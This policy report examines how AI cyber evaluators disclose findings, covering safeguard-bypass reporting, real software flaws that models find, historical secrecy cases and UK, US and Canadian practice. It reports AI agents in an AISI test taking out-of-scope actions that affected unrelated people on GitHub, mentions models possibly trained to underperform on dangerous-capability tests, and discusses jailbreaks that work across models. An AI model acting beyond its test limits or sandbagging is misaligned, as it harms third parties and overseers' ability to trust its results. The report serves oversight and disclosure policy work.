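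In this story, defenders use the capability to find ordinary flaws, each with an owner and a possible patch, and report them through the existing disclosure system rather than fix the capability itself. This is a sensible way to use a head start, but it requires owners to patch much faster than they have so far. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in open-source software and that, to its knowledge, developers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. But AISI's estimate suggests that defenders may have less than the year the story gives them.

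The proposal also depends on defining a dangerous capability. Many interviewees thought existing definitions were too vague, which could lead cautious companies to flood the coordinator with reports while others sent none. Companies worried that the government might leak their trade secrets, and that sharing results with competitors might break antitrust law. Employees and contractors had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

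Some parts of the system have appeared since 2024, and others have disappeared. The US rule requiring developers to report certain test results to the government ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Two months later, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Government testers also report directly to developers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the American testing body CAISI told OpenAI about two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

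These arrangements connect particular companies and agencies that already know each other. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a general clearinghouse, where an independent researcher could send a report and expect it to reach whoever protects the water supply, and none of these arrangements provides that. OpenAI also responded quickly to flaws in its own product, which it could fix by itself. That is little evidence of how fast anyone would respond to a report that several companies' models can plan attacks on power stations.

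### Reporting ways around safeguards

A safeguard bypass is a way of getting a model to do something its developer has tried to block. It is more like a software flaw than a capability is, because the developer owns the safeguard and can usually improve it. *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by the AI Security Institute and the NCSC, examined how far the usual disclosure methods would work for bypasses.

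The two agencies considered disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report safeguard bypasses, and bounty programmes, which also pay for these reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their advice. Developers should say clearly what counts as a successful bypass and deal with the weaknesses they already know about before inviting reports. They should also make each report easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving it a unique number. The agencies warned that sorting through reports takes a lot of work and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

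Their open questions show where the comparison with software gets difficult. They did not know how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody can tell how customers will use the model. The same method could produce a working attack on a laboratory network, which may be serious, or a paragraph from a textbook, which is not. They also asked how developers should cooperate on bypasses that work against several companies' models, and how public the programmes should be.

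By 2026, bypasses that work across many requests had made cooperation among developers more urgent. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argues that developers should treat these bypasses as a shared problem. If a researcher tells only one developer before publishing, users may try the same method on a competitor's model the next day. CERT/CC already handles similar cases in software by contacting all affected vendors before it publishes. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating bypasses, which would at least help developers agree on which reports to handle first.

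Developers of open-weight models can improve the safeguards in their next release, but not in copies that people are already running. A published bypass will work on those copies indefinitely. An evaluator can still report that the safeguards failed, since buyers need to know, but there is no later date when it becomes safe to explain how they failed.

### Real flaws found during tests

When a model finds an unknown flaw in a real product during an evaluation, the evaluator should handle it like any other software flaw. The vendor can write a patch, and it makes no difference to customers whether a person or a model found the flaw.

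Evaluators increasingly face this situation because simulated targets have become too easy for the best models. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a set of tests on real phones, routers, databases and other software. The testers plant no weaknesses and don't tell the model where to look. They give it a goal, such as reading a protected file, and check whether it succeeds. In early tests, models found previously unknown flaws in several products, and one model combined a number of them to reach private information on a phone. Irregular says it is disclosing these findings to the vendors.

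Some of the flaws turn up in runs that the model fails. Irregular hides markers in its test systems, and a model that mentions one it shouldn't have been able to see has probably got past a protection. Evaluators who look only at the final score could miss a flaw that affects millions of phones, so they need to check failed runs too.

Disclosing a flaw can also make it less useful for testing models. Once a vendor has published and patched the flaw, later models may have been trained on descriptions of it, so finding it is weaker evidence of their ability. Irregular handles this by recording the exact version of its tests and comparing models only on the same version at the same time. An evaluator might be tempted to delay reporting a flaw to preserve a good test question, but any delay leaves the product's users exposed.

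While preparing to release Astra, OpenAI tested whether the model could exploit 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 component, all of which had become public between June and August 2026. Astra also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. On 1 September, OpenAI announced the discovery without describing the flaws and said that it was disclosing them to V8's maintainers. Before the maintainers had finished their work, readers therefore knew that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws.

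In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra had found other unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during expert-led assessments. It did not say whether it had reported them. It presumably has or will, because its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that AI agents discover in other companies' software. But the policy sets no default deadline, so outsiders can't tell when to expect the details. OpenAI could publish the number of flaws it has reported and the date of each report without helping attackers much. An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic commitment to a finding, which lets it prove later that it had the finding at that time.

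The number of flaws is now the greatest strain on ordinary disclosure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the company's Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up.

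Vendors raised a related objection when Project Zero consulted them, saying that a harsh deadline could make them fix the team's reports ahead of more serious ones, and that vendors who couldn't meet it might stop trying. Those who find flaws can ease the burden on vendors by checking each flaw and suggesting a fix. Anthropic says it will send guidance with every report and, where possible, a patch or other protection. Its deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

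Finders also have trouble keeping up. The security company VulnCheck complained in 2026 that ten of Anthropic's findings were still not public after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline. Anthropic later gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue. The extension may well have been kind to overworked volunteers, but vendors have less reason to meet a deadline if they expect the finder to miss it too.

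Evaluators face a practical difficulty when one test reveals both a model's capability and a software flaw, because the two call for different disclosure timing. If a model breaks into a real controller in a laboratory, the evaluator can publish the model's success rate within weeks. But the evaluator must withhold the log of how it got in until the manufacturer has a fix and plants have had time to install it, which could take years.

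## What happened when other dangerous research was published or withheld?

Governments, scientific journals and AI researchers have all had to decide what to do with findings that could help an attacker. Five past cases give some evidence of how secrecy and publication work, although none of them shows what would have happened under the opposite decision.

### The Aurora generator test

In 2007, engineers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by sending commands to its controls. The Aurora test showed that a cyberattack could do lasting damage to power equipment. CNN obtained footage of the test and broadcast it that September. The US Department of Homeland Security kept the engineering papers under "For Official Use Only", a marking that restricts access to unclassified documents.

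The public could now learn from television that such an attack was possible, but an engineer at a small utility might not be allowed to see the papers she needed to find out whether her own equipment was at risk.

Some operators heard about Aurora early. NRC's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013), a set of papers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a June 2007 memo that called the chief nuclear officers of American power plants to a special meeting and requested "mandatory" attendance. Elsewhere on the grid, the work was evidently unfinished in October 2010, when the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, sent utilities another alert about Aurora and asked them to report their progress.

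Secrecy may have slowed the repairs, since a manager is unlikely to buy protective equipment if she can't read the full warning. But utilities are also slow to fix publicly known weaknesses, such as those Project Basecamp published. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of cost, someone would have had to compare utilities that received the full details in 2007 with similar ones that did not.

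DHS released the papers by mistake in 2014. In May, the journalist Scott Ainslie asked DHS for its records on Operation Aurora, an unrelated series of intrusions at Google and other companies. His request, posted on the public-records site MuckRock (Ainslie, 2014, *Operation Aurora*), named several of the companies and covered June 2009 to January 2012. In July, DHS sent him about 840 pages on the 2007 generator test. SecurityWeek reported that none of them concerned the intrusions and that DHS declined to comment.

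Dale Peterson of Digital Bond, the firm behind Basecamp, wrote that many of the pages were old weekly reports. Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* also said that the vast majority were of little interest, but that a few were more sensitive. No publicly known attack has used them. The release posed little danger to utilities that had fixed the problem in 2007, but it put any that had not at risk, and DHS couldn't warn them in advance because it didn't know it was releasing the pages.

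The Aurora papers became public because an official confused two files with the same name, not because anyone stole or deliberately leaked them. An evaluator who plans to keep an attack log secret until plants have replaced their equipment has to guard against this kind of error until then.

### Botulinum toxin in the milk supply

Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his graduate student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists poisoned the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. They estimated that an attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted their paper and planned to publish it on 25 May 2005.

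The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the journal not to publish the paper. Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* quotes a letter in which Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at HHS, called the paper a "road map for terrorists". He objected in particular to its detail about weak points in the supply chain and quantities of the toxin.

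PNAS delayed the paper for about four weeks to consider the objection, then published it on 28 June. The journal made no substantive changes, according to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005). Bruce Alberts was then president of the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal. His editorial in the same issue, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005), said that the paper raised important issues about what belongs in the open scientific literature.

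The delay protected less than it seemed to, because the paper's main idea had already reached a national audience. Wein had described the scenario in *The New York Times* in May, according to the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, and journalists already had copies of the paper. By asking the journal to withhold the finding, HHS could protect only the details.

Experts also disagreed about how much those details would help an attacker. A critique on the Federation of American Scientists website called the paper a mathematical model and "not a roadmap", because it assumed that terrorists could make enough of the toxin. If the critique was right, the paper offered little help with the hardest part of the attack.

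HHS had a legitimate security concern, but it was not a neutral judge, because the paper criticised the government's reliance on voluntary safety guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS. A government department that can stop publication on security grounds can also stop criticism of itself, even if its officials sincerely believe publication is dangerous. But an HHS spokesman pointed out in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* that his department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences of an attack.

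It is hard to tell whether publication made milk safer. Wein proposed testing every truckload, which he thought would cost consumers a few cents a gallon. But Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that the industry had already changed its processing after the attacks of September 2001, before the paper was published, and that Wein accepted that these changes might make his estimate of deaths too high.

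No known attack of this kind has followed, but that is very weak evidence about whether publication was dangerous. Suppose the chance of such an attack was 0.1% a year without the paper and 0.2% with it. Publication would have doubled the risk, but the chance of seeing no attack in the 21 years since would have fallen only from 98% to 96%. The same reasoning applies to evaluations of AI attacks on power grids. If the event is rare and terrible, its absence can't show that publishing was harmless, and a few months without an attack after a report is even weaker evidence.

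### The H5N1 influenza papers

HHS tried a compromise in a later dispute. In 2011, two groups funded by the US government separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it is often fatal. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* counts 364 deaths among 615 confirmed human cases by February 2013. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his group's paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*.

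The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get those details privately. HHS accepted this advice but had no power to impose it. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals agreed in principle, provided the government created a way to share the omitted details.

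The government never managed to set up a sharing system. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions American and Dutch rules against exporting sensitive information as one obstacle. The Congressional Research Service describes another, an international agreement under which countries supply flu samples and share in the benefits of the research. A country that sent samples and then could not read the results might stop sending them. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could set up a sharing system quickly, and they recommended publishing both papers in full. Alberts, who by then edited *Science*, supported their recommendation.

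The board met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation.

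The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper contained information that people could misuse directly. They doubted that health agencies would benefit soon, because existing surveillance was too weak to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The board had new information about the viruses, and its estimate of the danger fell at about the same time as the sharing plan collapsed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board did not say how much weight it gave to each reason. The reversal therefore does not by itself show that the original redaction was a mistake. In a letter that leaked within two weeks of the closed meeting, Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to bring about the reversal.

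HHS accepted the new advice in April, and the journals published the papers in May and June. NSABB also urged the government to build a system to control access to sensitive findings in future, which both the majority and the dissenters supported. *Nature*'s editors, however, decided they would no longer consider redacting key details from any paper or limiting access to selected readers.

The dispute began late because the agency that funded the experiments did not know the results could be misused until the groups had submitted their papers. Officials then had to invent a sharing system while two journals waited to publish. An evaluator who wants to publish a score and share the logs privately would do better to decide before the test who will receive the logs and who will rule on further requests, and to check whether the law allows sending the logs abroad.

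AI evaluators should usually find it easier than the flu researchers did to limit details to the people who need them. Perhaps only a few engineers at the model's developer and a few government specialists need a full attack log, whereas details about H5N1 were potentially useful to health laboratories in every country where the virus circulated.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It published a paper and released a much smaller version, but held back the full model, saying it was worried that people would use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

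During those nine months, OpenAI gave a few outside research groups private access to the model so that they could study possible misuse and ways to detect its writing. The H5N1 papers had lacked a system like this for sharing restricted material with selected researchers. OpenAI could manage it because it owned the model and had to choose only a handful of recipients.

In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of the same size as OpenAI's, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They did not need a leak, because OpenAI's paper explained the general method. By then, OpenAI had withheld the full model for about six months, roughly the lag that AISI now estimates between closed and open-weight models in cyber ability.

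When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and this statement seemed to support them. But investigators often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a spam message, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed. The lack of evidence also doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to criminals.

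The better argument for releasing the model in stages is that OpenAI could have stopped before publishing the full model's weights if its partners had found something alarming. Like weights, an evaluation's scores can't be taken back once published, which is a reason to release the least sensitive parts of an evaluation first and the rest after hearing from people who have examined it.

### The prompts withheld in 2024

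In 2024, academic researchers withheld something much smaller than a model, and people began to doubt their result almost immediately. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents could exploit publicly known flaws that the target's owner had not yet patched. They reproduced 15 such flaws, mostly in open-source software, and gave each of ten models five attempts at each one.

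When given the official description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. The other nine models never succeeded. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw.

Fang and colleagues described their agent in general terms, including its tools and its length (91 lines of code), but left its prompts out of the paper "for ethical reasons". They had shown OpenAI their findings before publication, and the company had asked them not to release the prompts publicly. The researchers offered to supply the prompts on request.

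OpenAI's request was probably not the only cause. Two months earlier, members of the same group had withheld the detailed steps behind *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024). They said security researchers commonly describe a method without giving attack instructions, and that they thought the downsides of a full release outweighed the benefits.

*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) argued that Fang and colleagues' evidence did not support their claim that LLM agents can exploit such flaws autonomously. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, easily found working attack code online for 11 of the flaws. The agent could search the web, so it might have copied that code instead of working out an attack from the description. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, with no web access, it failed. He could not check the original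 test because Fang and colleagues had released no code, data or model outputs.

Fang and colleagues reported that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 exploited nine of them. The model probably had not memorised those attacks, but the result does not show whether it looked them up during the test.

The prompt would also not have shown whether GPT-4 was devising attacks or finding and using other people's. That difference matters a great deal to someone defending a system for which no public attack exists. Records of the runs could have shown it, and Fang and colleagues could have summarised them by reporting how many successful runs had opened a page containing attack code. Attackers would have learned almost nothing from that number.

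Fang and colleagues had faced the same problem when reading a rival evaluation, which found much weaker performance. They said they couldn't easily explain the difference because its developers had not released the details of their agent, but they guessed that the prompt was largely responsible. If they were right, a good prompt was useful to attackers in 2024, and withholding it also hid one of the main reasons for the score.

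The group kept to its policy for a while. A later version of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which reviews work in this field, lists three of the group's 2024 papers as providing neither source code nor prompts. In March 2025, three of the four people who had written the paper on known flaws helped to produce a public test. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) released data and code for testing agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The best agents exploited up to 13% of them in five attempts when given a description of the flaw. This doesn't refute the earlier 87%, because the flaws and the agents were different, but it shows that a score on one set of targets is a poor guide to performance on another.

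Publishing the new test, CVE-Bench, let other people correct and reuse it. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that later auditing found problems with how CVE-Bench judged success, and that a new version fixed them. OpenAI, which had asked in 2024 for the prompts to be kept secret, used 34 of the 40 tasks to evaluate GPT-5.3-Codex and reported the result in the model's system card.

AI models have since become much better at exploiting known flaws. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working attacks from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser without human help. A prompt written for GPT-4 would now barely help an attacker, so any protection Fang and colleagues gained by withholding it is mostly gone. Readers still can't tell how many of its 13 successful attacks GPT-4 copied from the web.

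## What do government evaluators publish, and what do they withhold?

Government institutes have more to withhold than the academics who kept their GPT-4 prompts private. They often test models before release with the safeguards off, and some work with agencies that hold secret information about attackers. Britain's AISI regularly publishes the results of cyber tests on named models. Its American counterpart has published detailed reports mainly on Chinese models. Canada has advised evaluators on which details to share and with whom.

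### The United Kingdom

In February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) said that it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It said the confidentiality was to prevent manipulation, and did not mention attackers. Presumably it worried that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

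AISI also said that it was not a regulator, that it did not aim to declare any model safe, and that developers were responsible for their own release decisions. If a developer ignores AISI's private advice, publishing the results is one of the few ways AISI can pressure the company.

In May 2024, AISI published results for five models already on the market, under the pseudonyms Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Several could solve hacking challenges meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Hiding the models' names can't have done much for security, since anyone could try the models and an attacker would learn very little from results on such easy challenges. It may have done more for AISI's relations with the developers, which were giving it access voluntarily.

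AISI began naming models later that year, when it and its American counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. By 2026 it was naming them regularly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covered a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the next major result, in which an OpenAI model became the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Readers could not have checked that conclusion if AISI had called the two models Red and Purple, because they would not have known whether the same company made both.

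The Zero Energy results of 1 December 2026 show how much the AI Security Institute (AISI) now discloses. The table below draws on AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) and on what Help Net Security, Mathur and Diario TI (*GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*) wrote about the accompanying technical report.

| Part of the report | What AISI published | What it probably withheld |
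|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Two models succeeded in every completed run and a third always failed | Nothing obvious |
| Model identity | The names of all three models, and the fact that it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Nothing obvious |
| Test conditions | Safeguards and internet access off, no human defenders, software updates from before September 2026, time, cost and computing used, and the router error | Details of the elicitation |
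| Test materials | The models' goal and a general description of the network | The files needed to rebuild the range, and the full prompts and scaffolding |
| Run records | The kinds of technical work the models did | Complete logs |
| Discovered flaws | None mentioned in the press accounts | Unclear |

The last column is partly an inference from AISI's policy of keeping its methods confidential. The press accounts describe the models' attacks only in general terms, and none mentions a release of the range or the logs. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI therefore has a practical reason not to release files that later models could learn from.

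It is also unclear whether the runs exposed new flaws in real products or the models only found new ways to combine known weaknesses. If the models found an unknown flaw, AISI would have good reason to leave it out of the report until the vendor had a fix.

In a two-week project, AISI used several frontier models to search for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. It found several real problems, fixed them and then described the exercise publicly. Disclosure was simpler in this case because AISI owned the platform and did not have to negotiate an embargo with anyone.

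AISI disclosed that it had misjudged how soon a model would complete the Zero Energy range. Diario TI reports that AISI had expected no public model to do so in 2026, but AISI said, "It was solved the first time we used it." Admitting the mistake helps readers decide how much to trust AISI's next forecast.

AISI said in its announcement that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". It probably meant that the models could do better than they had in its tests, since it had just called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". But readers could misread the sentence as a hint that AISI was withholding a more alarming result.

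AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its report 18 days after testing ended. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, so customers had it for about two weeks before they could read the result. That delay is short compared with the four to seven months that AISI thinks open-weight models need to catch up.

Other results have taken longer to reach the public, and some may never have been published. When AISI published its comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026, it revealed that the earlier figure of six to ten months came from internal evaluations in 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the July comparison as AISI's first public one. AISI had therefore held the earlier estimate for at least six months. Utilities could have used the estimate for planning, and it seems unlikely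 to have helped an attacker, though AISI may have thought it too rough to publish.

Holding back whole evaluations can also distort the public's view of progress. The AI Security Institute had been testing models since November 2023, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends. Suppose an institute tests ten models in a year and publishes only the three highest scores. Every number may be correct, but readers will think the typical new model is more dangerous than it is. A list of all the models tested, even without scores, would show readers how selective the institute had been.

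### AISI's report on its own testing incident

On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had acted outside the limits of a cyber test and affected people and organisations unconnected to it. AISI published its *Incident Report* and a longer technical report on 4 August.

AISI reported that it ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. It attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also described its own mistakes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had given the agents faulty instructions in some runs.

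Before publishing, AISI informed GitHub, the software platform where some of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. AISI also contacted other affected parties. This order resembles coordinated disclosure, since AISI told the people who could limit the harm shortly before it told the public. The post named GitHub and the models but not the individuals the agents had targeted.

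The August report was fairly full for an organisation reporting on itself. But AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because GitHub had to act on it and members of the public had seen some of the activity. AISI was also investigating its own conduct, though it planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It had not yet settled the scope of that review. It was also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. If AISI publishes both sets of findings, readers will be better able to judge whether the August report was complete.

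The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to this and other companies' incidents by saying that relying only on detection after an incident would not be enough. AISI had just admitted to that weakness, though Whitehouse did not single out AISI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it improved its security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed its tests. It then resumed most of its work. In the Zero Energy test, models ran without internet access, which made the test safer but removed tools and information that a real attacker would have. AISI was right to disclose this, because readers comparing the score with earlier ones might otherwise misjudge how much the models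 had improved.

### The United States

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It had that name for most of the work described here. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives its latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a presidential order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

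The institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to their models before and after release. It then published results for named American models in the joint reports with AISI. For instance, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best other model tested solved 35%.

Since it became CAISI, its most detailed public evaluations have been of Chinese models. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the American models ahead, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. It also found that one of the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common way around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American leadership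 and warned against relying on foreign AI.

CAISI later published evaluations of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July 2026, it joined UK AISI to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published success rates with 95% confidence intervals and explained that the main benchmark gives a model a flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack. Readers could therefore tell that the score did not measure how well Kimi K3 finds flaws.

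CAISI's publications treat foreign and domestic models differently. Its reports on Chinese models include American models mainly for comparison. Its work with OpenAI on the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities was much narrower than a full evaluation of how much an American model could help an attacker.

Some of the difference is practical: anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, so CAISI doesn't need an agreement with the developer and has no trade secrets to protect. The government also asked for different things. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models' alignment with Communist Party talking points. It also told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but didn't ask it to publish those results.

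CAISI reported that leading Chinese models trailed American ones and that some of the Chinese models had weak safeguards. Both findings may well be right, but the models that completed Zero Energy were American. An American water utility manager who wanted a detailed government test of those models would have had to read a British report.

CAISI has tested many more models than its publications cover. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It said that developers often provided versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force whose members include the Defense and Energy departments and the NSA.

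The public knows very little about the classified cyber tests, including which models the government has tried against which targets. Officials can use such a test without publishing it. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's Claude models and gave the company a list of warning signs that Anthropic's technical staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Similarly, an agency could tell a developer which kinds of request about industrial controllers to block without revealing the weakness that makes those requests dangerous.

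That approach can improve safeguards, but it doesn't help a utility exposed to attackers who use open-weight models. The utility also needs a warning it can read, even if it only identifies the type of equipment to disconnect.

NIST also withholds some ordinary test materials. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme to evaluate models on sequestered data, meaning data it keeps from developers.

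In the most recent American change, on 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary incident practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices call for organisations to share information about incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. AISI's August report would easily have met that standard.

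These practices, however, will not produce many reports on capabilities. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an incident occurs only when an agent does something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. If a tester tells a model to attack a simulated power station and the model succeeds, it has followed instructions, so there is no incident to report. The evaluator can therefore follow all ten practices without telling anyone about the finding, even though it may matter far more to utilities than a minor breach of the test's rules.

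### Canada

*What information should AI evaluators share?* gives non-binding advice on how to write a report. It is a blog post from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, and is part of a series by members of an international network of such institutes.

ISED recommends that evaluators be as open as they can by default, explaining the purpose of a test, how they ran it, exactly which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. AISI's 2024 approach was to keep its methods confidential and publish a selection of results, but its reports have since moved towards what ISED recommends.

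ISED also wants evaluators to publish confidence intervals, which show how much a score might change with a different set of similar questions. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the choice of questions could explain the difference. Publishing the interval would hardly help an attacker, but a utility choosing a model to test its defences could use it to avoid paying more for a meaningless difference.

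Under what ISED calls selective disclosure, evaluators withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test. The post mentions three kinds of material to consider withholding. The first is data that is dangerous in itself, such as questions and answers about carrying out cyberattacks. Evaluators should instead explain how they created and checked the data, and perhaps provide harmless invented examples. The second is what they learn about getting around safeguards, if it would help attackers. The third is enough of the test questions to keep later models from learning the answers.

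ISED says evaluators still disagree about how many questions to withhold. Withholding half may not be enough, because a developer can use the published half to generate similar questions and train on those. ISED therefore thinks evaluators would need to withhold a large proportion to reduce the problem substantially. Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. If the model does much better on the public ones, it may have seen them in training.

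The recommended level of detail depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result, with little risk of misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve their models. For a test of AI attacks on a fictional water plant, the evaluator could publish the success rate and test conditions, tell a national agency which weaknesses the model exploited, and give the developer the logs that show how the model's safeguards failed.

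ISED's examples of trusted bodies do not include utilities, which may need more detail than the public to protect their equipment. The post also barely covers unknown flaws that a model finds in a third party's product, such as a pump controller. The controller's manufacturer needs more information about such a flaw than the AI developer does.

ISED advises evaluators to specify the model they tested, and it doesn't list model identity among the details to withhold. This advice would weigh against Frenos's decision to withhold the names of its ten models and against AISI's early use of pseudonyms. ISED also tells evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the information they share, and a ranking of models by their ability to attack industrial systems might call for such care. But an evaluator following the advice would need a specific reason to leave the names out.

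The post's advice covers what to include in a report but not how to decide whether to publish one. An institute could follow every recommendation and still publish only three reports after testing 40 models.

### Sharing between institutes

The network behind ISED's post includes government bodies from Canada, Britain, the United States, the European Union, France, Singapore and elsewhere. Its members have mostly published work on methods. In a joint exercise in 2025, for example, several of them ran AI agents on existing cyber benchmarks to see how the testing set-up affected results. They did not try to rank the models. Such work is useful, and it is fairly safe because the challenges are already public.

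Unpublished results are a harder problem. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share information and test models together, and both have access to models from the leading American developers. A smaller country may not have this access, even though its power stations face the same attackers. ISED suggests that evaluators could securely share methods for getting around safeguards with members of the network as well as with developers.

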